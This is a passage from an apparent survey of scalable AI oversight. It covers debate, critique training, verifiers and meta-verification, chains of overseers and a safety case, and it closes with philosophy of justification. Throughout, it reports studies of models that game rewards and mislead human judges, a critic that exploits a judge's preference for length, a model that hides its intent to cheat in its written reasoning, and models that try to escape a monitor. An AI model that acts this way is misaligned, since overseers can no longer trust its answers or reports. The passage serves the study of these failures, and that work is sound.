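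This argument assumes that the models' only goal is to win, so it fails if both also aim to keep the security hole in place. Their rewards must also be opposed, because a critic rewarded equally for agreeing and objecting gains nothing by exposing a flaw.

The reviewer also has to try speaking up during training, because training can't reinforce something the reviewer never does. Avoiding certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them is called *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues list a solution to this problem among the key assumptions of their safety case. One proposal is to check whether either debater would have earned a much higher reward by trying more strategies. If exposing the hole would have won the debate, a large missed gain would be a warning sign. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that such a search would find the strategies the debaters were avoiding.

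## What happens when models are trained on the judge's verdicts?

Most experiments so far have used models that were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Training on them changes the arguments the judge sees, because a model rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer will learn to write whatever the judge accepts, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of wrong answers written in one style and 5% of all other wrong answers. If a model uses this style for 2% of its wrong answers, the judge accepts 6.5% of its wrong answers overall and looks reliable in a test. But training reinforces the style each time the judge accepts it. Once the model uses it for every wrong answer, the same judge accepts 80% of them. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

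### Learning to persuade people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in ordinary training on human feedback. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and ten minutes to check each program, on which they could run their own tests.

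Training hardly improved the models' correctness, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
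| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and it gave the reward model none of the passage. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and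 the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study.

In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues defend hiding the passage from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long article either. That reason doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The question-answering results therefore show what training does when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right. The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and dispute only how much standard training does so.

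### Does the protocol reward honesty?

A developer can estimate what a protocol rewards before training anything on it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure called the *agent score difference* (ASD). They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. Then

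ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>,

where *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability it gives the false answer when the model argues for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. A positive score means that honesty earns more than lying, and a negative score means the opposite.

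The judge's accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model chooses which answer to defend and is right 90% of the time, and the judge always believes it. The judge is then 90% accurate, but the ASD is zero because the model would have received the same reward for lying, so nothing in the training would keep it truthful.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the advocates. They calculated the results with a version of the formula that avoids infinite values and simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), so the highest possible score is 2.

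| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, rewarding agreement with its own opinion | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions (similar to RLHF) | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37–1.42 |

At best, debate made the judge's belief in an honest model about 71 points higher than its belief in a dishonest one. The judge's own opinion already gave a 62-point difference, so debate added fairly little on these easy problems. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, which suggests this judge was easier to mislead when it asked questions.

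The measure depends on models told to argue for either side, and training might produce lies that none of them would try. It is also an average, and a protocol that rewards honesty on most questions can still reward a disastrous lie on one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the worst scores as well.

### Training debaters and consultants

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to debate questions about hidden stories. At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches. The debate continued from both, and the judge's final confidence showed which speech had helped more. Training then made speeches like that one more likely. The researchers trained consultants the same way but without an opponent. Neither kind of training used the correct answers.

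The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on human verdicts because the original version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Training the debaters raised their win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Trained consultants convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy with them did not improve.

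Debaters and consultants learned different habits in training. Debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted from the story. Consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, though the drop in quotation varied a lot. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so part of what they learned was specific to the training judge.

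Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore came from showing judges both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other added little.

### A stronger model and a fixed judge

The Google DeepMind group that compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks in 2024 has since trained a much more capable model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater.) The trained model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite,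 stayed fixed during training and judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's was the share that rejected it.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a weak judge's verdicts and training on the answer key.

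The stability matters more than the extra two points because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't tell when to stop training. But the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may account for some of the delay in reward hacking.

The critic could also hack the judge. The judge favoured longer critiques, so in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably end in judge-hacking unless developers restrict the players. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) did make the solver more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

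Letting the solver reply to the critique helped somewhat here, unlike in most tests with fixed models. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, reward hacking set in sooner, but the replies compensated for that. Training still raised accuracy when they instructed models to behave in misaligned ways, and raised it more with debate. That is encouraging, but overriding an instruction in a prompt may be much easier than overriding an aim that a model acquired in training.

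### When the judge learns too

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that a critic may help mainly by protecting a judge that has exploitable weaknesses. It used a version of the original pixel game in which the judge, a weak image classifier, saw four of an image's 36 squares. A consultant chose an answer and all four squares, while in debate an opponent chose two of the squares.

The players were search programs, and the researchers controlled how strongly they optimized for winning by making them *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from the top part of the list. Its play ranges from fully random, when that part is the whole list, to always choosing the best option, when that part contains only that option.

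With a fixed judge, the consultant chose the right answer less often when it tried harder, by 3 to 23 points across six sets of images. In debate, accuracy ended between 4 points lower and 2 points higher than with random play. At full strength, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy. But averaging the judge's opinion over random sets of squares came within 3 points of debate's best results, so the opponent mostly prevented a loss of accuracy.

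The researchers then used the true labels to train judges on the evidence each protocol produced. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the proposed answer, consultants chose the right digit 94% of the time. Two-turn debates did about as well, and four-turn debates scored 88–89%. Adding an opponent did very little to improve accuracy once the judge had learned how the players selected evidence.

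Kenton and colleagues' judge was also fixed, so their results could have the same explanation. This would still be a useful benefit, because nobody can train a judge on answers that nobody knows. But the theory predicts a different benefit, that debate lets a judge settle questions it couldn't settle alone. The pixel game is also a poor test of that prediction, because its players can't make arguments.

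### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can also train a model to write justifications that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model, the *prover*, against a much smaller *verifier* on school mathematics problems. The prover played two roles. Each round of training had three parts:

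1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the answer key.
2. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. The "sneaky" prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced it.

The next verifier learned from the new solutions as well, so the sneaky prover had to find subtler errors each time.

The researchers also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. After several rounds of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as they had been before training, and more of them were right. The game worked when the verifier was roughly a thousandth of the prover's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of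 that size, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

The readable solutions were less accurate than those of the prover trained only on answers, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. To avoid the tax, they have one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, turn the solution into one that the verifier can check. In their experiment with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both reached only 22.3%. That model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor score. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

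Both versions of the game need known correct answers during training. For research or policy questions without them, developers would have to hope that models trained to write checkable solutions in mathematics would also write them for these questions.

### Is the accepted reason the real reason?

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it follows none of the solver's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an explanation of how the model reached it.

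A critic can show that a reason doesn't support an answer, but not that the reason played no part in producing the answer. Suppose a model recommends a supplier because the user seemed to favour it, then justifies the choice with an accurate price comparison. The critic finds no error, and the recommendation may well be good. But the comparison is a poor guide to what the model will do when the user favours the most expensive supplier.

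Written reasoning may not be complete. The DeepSeek-R1 models described earlier, for example, often reached the right answer without correcting an error inserted into their reasoning, so they can't simply have followed the written steps.

Training can make written reasoning even less complete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its intent but kept cheating. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning.

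A critic rewarded for attacking a model's private reasoning could create the same pressure to leave things out. Kenton and colleagues' debaters reason in a private section that neither the judge nor the opponent sees, and argue only about the public solution. Kirchner and colleagues recommend a similar separation, partly because training the reasoning might teach a model to hide its intentions. This separation protects the private reasoning as a separate source of evidence, but the debate then never tests whether the public justification matches that reasoning.

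Their judge also only has to decide whether the final answer is right, so a solver with a correct answer and a faulty argument is supposed to win. This kind of debate training rewards correct answers, and it rewards sound reasons only to the extent that they help convince the judge.

### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025 concerns the research agent in a sealed datacentre, and defines honesty as giving correct answers, so it doesn't depend on the agent's real reasons. It rests on four claims:

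1. *Training worked*: the agent has become good at the debate game, so neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. *The game rewards honesty*: an agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. *Honesty lasts*: this share stays below a known limit while the agent is in use.
4. *Errors are tolerable*: an agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

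The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that exploration hacking did not distort the training. They suggest training a model to predict the gains from further exploration, or freezing one debater and training its opponent harder to see whether the frozen one starts losing. They expect a real guarantee will also need new methods for examining a model's internals.

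The second claim relies on theorems about how debate behaves at equilibrium, and it assumes that judges have no systematic biases. Random mistakes should average out during training, but a bias that debaters can exploit will not. For example, the first critics that Kenton and colleagues trained became very good at the game by exploiting the judge's preference for length, so the verdicts got worse as the critics became more skilled.

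The third claim depends on training continuing while the agent works. Developers would use debates to evaluate each of the agent's answers and actions, and would retrain it at regular intervals. This limits how far its behaviour can drift if it meets new kinds of task or had only pretended to be honest during training. But the agent will take some bad actions before the next update, so the fourth claim requires a setting in which a few bad actions do little damage.

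Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are bad, which allows about ten bad actions on average. If faking a research result convincingly would take 50 bad actions, the agent is unlikely to manage it. But if a single action could release dangerous software, at least one such action would be almost certain in the worst case. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error does as much harm as possible and the errors work together. They therefore reset the datacentre after each run, and accept the agent's final paper only if it passes several separate debates.

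Even then, a paper could mislead its readers without containing a false statement. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this risk and conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. Where one error could be catastrophic, they suggest having the agent propose many actions and screening them before it carries any out, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

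## Who checks the critic?

A critic can be wrong, so its critique needs checking, and so does that check. Extra levels of checking are useful only if each is easier or more reliable than the one below. If judging a critique is as hard as judging the answer, a second critic just adds another opinion.

The simplest arrangement is for a critic to check itself. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a model's critique of a conference paper. Four people who worked from the critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The model gave an 8 and found nothing wrong with its own critique, but a reviewer who went back to the manuscript worried that the critique might be biased or poorly validated.

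### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They reason that a critique has already picked out the steps that matter, so whoever judges it is like a manager who evaluates the staff's assessments without redoing the work.

They recruited 32 graduates and gave them multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, 64 for each of five tasks. The work had up to four stages, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each:

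1. *Answer*: a person answers the question and explains why.
2. *Critique*: a person reads two such answers, compares them and gives an answer of their own.
3. *Critique of critique*: a person reads two critiques as well as the two original answers, and again gives an answer.
4. *Third-level critique*: a person does the same with two critiques of critiques and everything before them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

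| Task | Answer | Critique | Critique of critique | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – |

People also grew more confident at the higher levels, and they usually took no longer even though they had more to read.

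The higher levels use more work in total, which could explain the gains. A third-level critique takes seven pieces of writing: two answers, two critiques, two critiques of critiques and the third-level critique. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with other ways of using seven pieces. In mathematics, a majority vote among seven separate answers was right 85.9% of the time. A vote among five critiques of the same two answers scored 88.3%, and a vote among three critiques of critiques scored 91.1%. The third-level critique still did best, at 93.8%. A simple count of the answers at the levels below would have scored 87.5%, so the third-level critics weren't just counting.

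The same control removes most of the second level's advantage. A critique of critiques takes as much work as a vote among three critiques. It beat that vote by 4.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 on the puzzles, 1.0 on the civil service exam and 0.2 in English, and tied with it in Chinese. One question is worth 1.6 points, so only the mathematics lead exceeds two questions.

The participants in these experiments had similar abilities, and nobody was trying to mislead anyone. Everyone could also see the original question, so they could ignore the critiques and solve it themselves. The scores show that people answer better when they have more of other people's work to read, but not that they can tell a sound critique from a faulty one.

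### When a model writes the critiques

Wen and colleagues then had people judge the work of two Qwen models on harder questions that the models usually answered better than the participants did. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the critiques of critiques. A person read up to one of these levels and then gave the final answer.

| Questions and model | Person alone | After two answers | After critiques too | After critiques of critiques too |
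|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

In three of the four rows, accuracy peaked when people read the model's critiques and fell when they also read the next level. The falls were one to three questions out of 64, and the fourth row shows the opposite pattern, so the experiment can't establish where the peak lies. The largest gain in every row came from reading the model's two answers, before any critiques.

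After reading the critiques, people were 5 to 9 points more accurate than the critiques themselves in the same three rows, so they did add something of their own. But the researchers had removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. The questions a model always gets wrong are the ones where its critiques are most likely to repeat its mistake, and where an overseer would most need help.

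Models working without people gained little from extra levels of critique. When Qwen2.5-14B read two wrong answers, its critique reached the right one about 1% of the time. When one input was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time at that level and 52.3% at the third. It mostly repeated whatever its inputs agreed on. Both models in this test were small, and neither had been trained to criticise critiques.

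### Checking whether the flaws exist

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to check a critic. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a *verifier* that could grade mathematical proofs without a reference solution. They first rewarded it for matching human experts' grades, but saw that it could give the right grade for the wrong reason. If an expert gives a proof 0 because its induction step fails, a verifier that also gives it 0 but blames a division by zero that isn't there still earns the full reward.

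Their remedy was *meta-verification*, which means checking whether the flaws that a critic reports exist and whether they justify its verdict. The training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs.
2. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed.
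3. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and a grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.
4. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses, again with 1, 0.5 or 0.
5. A second model, the *meta-verifier*, learned to grade analyses as the mathematicians had.
6. The verifier trained again, with its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade.

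With the last step in place, the verifier that invents a division by zero gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects the fabrication. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the quality scores and the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

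Steps 2 and 4 use human labels. As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with an automatic procedure. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and several meta-verifications check every analysis that reports a flaw. If a majority of them confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof receives that grade. If they confirm no reported flaw, it receives a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. This procedure did all the labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

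The procedure checks reported flaws a second time, which can catch false alarms, but it doesn't recheck an analysis that finds nothing wrong, even though that analysis may have missed a flaw.

The finished model both writes and checks proofs. At first, when it had to do both in one go, it tended to call its proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. The researchers changed this by basing 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains why it fails earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns 0.

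For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of at least 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and for most of the other problems the model had correctly identified what was wrong with its proofs.

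These results are good evidence that the method works on competition problems. But the 64 checks provide less protection than 64 independent checks would, because they all come from one model. If that model can't apply a theorem correctly, it may miss a proof's misuse of the theorem every time.

### Verifiers compared with experts

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge harder proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read 888 model-written proofs in full and recorded every error, separating fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. A verifier had to give a verdict and its reasons. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to compare both with the experts' notes.

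On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to match the experts', the figure was 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on inadequate reasons. Averaged over all the models, the drop was 12.3 points. The best model overall was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a score of 65.1. (This is the harmonic mean of two percentages, for valid proofs accepted and invalid proofs rejected.)

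gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessments of the verifiers 96.7% of the time when it had the experts' notes, but it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs when it had to judge them without notes. Even a weak verifier can easily compare a critique with an expert's list of errors, because the expert has already done the hard work of finding them. The 96.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would check critiques of a proof that no expert has read.

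Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier. On a test of 94 proofs that scored only its verdicts, rewarding it for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised its score from 66.4 to 69.0. After further training on additional proofs, it still accepted 23% of the invalid proofs. Running it eight times on each proof, and accepting the proof only if every run did, cut this to 15%. If the runs had erred independently, all eight would have accepted an invalid proof less than once in 100,000 times. Repeating the check catches occasional slips, but the verifier keeps missing the same difficult flaws.

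### Verifiers trained without an answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a verifier without expert labels or known answers. They had one model check every step of a solution 16 times and used the majority verdict on each step as its label. They then trained the verifier, a smaller model, on these labels. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the verifier scored 67.5, compared with 63.9 for a model trained on single checks.

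It also beat a model trained on labels from a checker that was given the right answers, which scored 66.4. The researchers think having the answers misled that checker, which passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and failed sound steps when it was wrong. The monitors that Yeadon and colleagues tested on physics solutions had the same weakness. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps without seeing the models' labels. Their labels matched the majority verdicts on 89% of the steps and single checks on 76%.

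They also tried a form of meta-verification, in which the model criticised its own check and then revised it. This worked better than a single check but not as well as the vote.

Agreement is useful as a label but fails as a direct reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the majority answer among its own attempts, it improved for about 150 training steps and then collapsed, having learned to write the same wrong answer every time. The trained verifier was a more stable source of rewards, but models exploited it too. Some ended their work with an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the verifier graded that problem instead and gave full marks.

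All of this work was on mathematics. The team removed human judgement from the training, but still needed solutions marked by people to show that the method worked.

### What another level can add

A written proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, so another level of checking can help because someone spends more effort on the same material. For a claim about the world, the available material may not settle the question, however long anyone studies it.

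*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives the example of a question about what "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" found about mitochondrial decay. A model should report the study's conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't, but a model that invents a plausible conclusion can produce the same text in both cases. A second judge who reads only that text, or only the first judge's opinion of it, is no better able than the first to tell the cases apart. Looking for the study would show whether it exists.

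They prove a version of this for a supervisor who sees only text and lacks the resources to verify it. They propose giving the supervisor more information, such as how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote. In their tests, this signal picked out the right answer from a pair of one right and one wrong 76% of the time. Combinations of text features, such as length and hedging, never exceeded 70%. The signal can also mislead. Mason and Anand found that models were more certain when inventing citations than when giving real ones.

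More levels of critique can therefore help with a capability gap, but they help with an information gap only if a critic at one of those levels obtains the missing evidence.

### Chains of overseers

So far each level has checked the same piece of work, and a higher level could repair a mistake made lower down. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses the term *nested scalable oversight* for a different kind of series, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. A mistake at any step puts an untrustworthy model in charge of the next, so every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of ten succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). For the chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

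A developer could shorten the chain, but then each overseer would face a much stronger model. Engels, Baek and their co-authors describe this trade-off with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They give each model one rating as an overseer and another as a model trying to escape oversight. The overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>),

where *D* is the other model's rating minus the overseer's. With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a deficit of 400 points it is 1 in 11. The chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step.

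Suppose the first overseer and the final model are 800 points apart in general capability, and each point of capability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. The table shows how likely the chain is to succeed if the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model, and if neither role has an advantage.

| Steps | Capability gap per step | Success per step, easier to oversee | Whole chain, easier to oversee | Whole chain, no advantage |
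|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% | 0.03% |

When overseeing is easier, four steps work best. Each additional step makes the others easier but adds another chance to fail, and beyond four steps the added risk outweighs the benefit. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when overseeing isn't easier, so a chain helps only if overseers already have an advantage.

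They estimated the ratings from four games between models. In Debate, a judge had to pick the side that was right. In Mafia, a group had to identify a hidden opponent by discussion. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looked for a deliberately planted fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise. For a capability gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they predict these chances of success:

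| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate leads mostly because of how it is scored. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, and the predicted accuracy is less than two percentage points above that.

These figures are rough. The models in the experiments spanned only about 270 points, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. The researchers simulated single steps and multiplied the results, and no one has run a full chain. They also instructed models to misbehave because they couldn't train the commercial ones to do so. Real steps may also depend on one another. A corrupted overseer might deliberately approve a corrupted successor, which would make later failures more likely. But if the same weakness makes several steps fail together, the whole chain fails less often than the product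 suggests.

The risk also compounds when the process is repeated. If each complete round of oversight has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance of getting through seven rounds without one is less than half.

### Where the checking stops

Every one of these systems accepts some verdict without a further check.

| System | Last check | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques of critiques | A person's answer at the top level | That person's ability to solve the question with help |
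| DeepSeekMath-V2, automatic labels | A vote among meta-verifications, or a search that finds no flaw | Experts' grades from earlier rounds of training |
| AdvancedMathBench | A comparison with an expert's notes | The expert's reading of the proof |
| ScalePRM | A vote among 16 checks | One model's tendency to be right more often than wrong |
| Chain of overseers | The first overseer | The assumption that it is trustworthy |

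Marro and colleagues end the chain of critics with a witness, a small piece of evidence, such as a failing test, that the judge can check directly. A critic can also object that an answer leaves out too much to verify with reasonable effort, which counts as a valid critique if the judge agrees. An answer too obscure to check is therefore still open to critique, and the judge never needs another critic to say whether an obscure step is right.

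Using a different model for the last check does not by itself make that check a better place to stop. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because both tend to make the same kinds of error. By that standard, checking that ends with ScalePRM's labels ends too early. A failing test is an acceptable place to stop because the result does not depend on any model's judgment. An expert's grade is also independent of the models, but it can still be wrong, and developers who rely on it have decided not to check further. Whether they are justified in stopping there is an older problem about reasons, which arises for every such chain of checks.

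## Can the checking of reasons stop without being arbitrary?

Greek sceptics challenged every claim to knowledge by asking what supports the reason given for it, and then what supports that support. Later philosophers' replies apply to debate and critique with few changes.

### Agrippa's trilemma

The sceptics' argument starts from the principle that a belief can justify another only if it is itself supported by reasons. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, if this principle applies to every belief, the reasons must go on forever, come round in a circle, or stop at a belief with no reason behind it. Philosophers call this *Agrippa's trilemma*, after an ancient sceptic. If none of these outcomes is acceptable, nobody has a reason to believe anything.

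The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* presents three theories of justification as responses to this argument:

- *Foundationalism*: some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Seeing that a light is on may be enough to justify believing it.
- *Coherentism*: beliefs support one another as parts of a system, so none has to come first.
- *Infinitism*: the series of reasons has no end, but nobody has to recite it all. According to Peter Klein, its best-known defender, a person needs further reasons to be available and must give as many as the situation demands.

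Robert Brandom and Michael Williams question the demand that people justify every belief before they are entitled to hold it. On their *default-and-challenge* view, some claims stand until someone gives a reason to doubt them, and merely asking "how do you know?" doesn't count as one.

Debate relies on both foundations and coherence. Its end points are foundations, because the judge settles them by looking rather than by hearing another argument. Cross-examination tests coherence, since separate copies of the coder have to give matching answers. But matching answers can still be false, as when two copies misremember a library in the same way. Incoherence exposes a lie only where the facts are closely connected, as they are in a photograph. A false statement about one setting in a program may conflict with nothing else the coder has said.

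An infinitist could say that a debate with a depth limit ends once the coder has given enough reasons for the purpose and could give more. But being able to give another reason doesn't show that the reason would be good, because false claims can also have a long supply of reasons. For example, the debater who denied that a large number had factors could keep dividing the range of possible factors and defending each part.

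Proposer-critic debate is closest to default and challenge, because the judge has little reason to reject an answer unless the critic objects. This puts the burden on the critic, which makes obfuscated arguments effective. In the physics debates, honest debaters were sure that something was wrong but couldn't say what. A rule that lets a claim stand until someone finds a specific fault would have favoured their opponents.

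In the random checks that Li and colleagues proposed, Bob picks a subclaim and Alice has to defend it, even though he has no reason to doubt that subclaim in particular. Default-and-challenge philosophers would let Alice ignore such a challenge in conversation, but it is useful to an overseer because it can expose a flaw that nobody suspects.

### Being justified and showing it

William Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from showing that one is. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, but couldn't prove that eyesight is reliable. Willis, in *Why Pragmatism Cannot Save Us*, observes that the regress threatens our ability to give reasons, although philosophers often present it as a threat to having justification at all. If Alston is right, a belief can be justified even when the person who holds it runs out of reasons to give.

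This distinction applies to both sides of a debate. An experienced programmer may reliably recognise unsafe code but be unable to explain how, and the same may be true of a model. Debate tests only what a debater can show, so the judge can reject an answer that the debater was right to believe. That risk is reasonable when the judge has no independent grounds for trusting the debater's intuition.

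The judge can be justified in accepting what a screen displays without first proving that their eyes and the computer work. But a developer who wants to rely on thousands of such verdicts needs further evidence about the judge, because the developer's safety case has to show other people that the judge is reliable.

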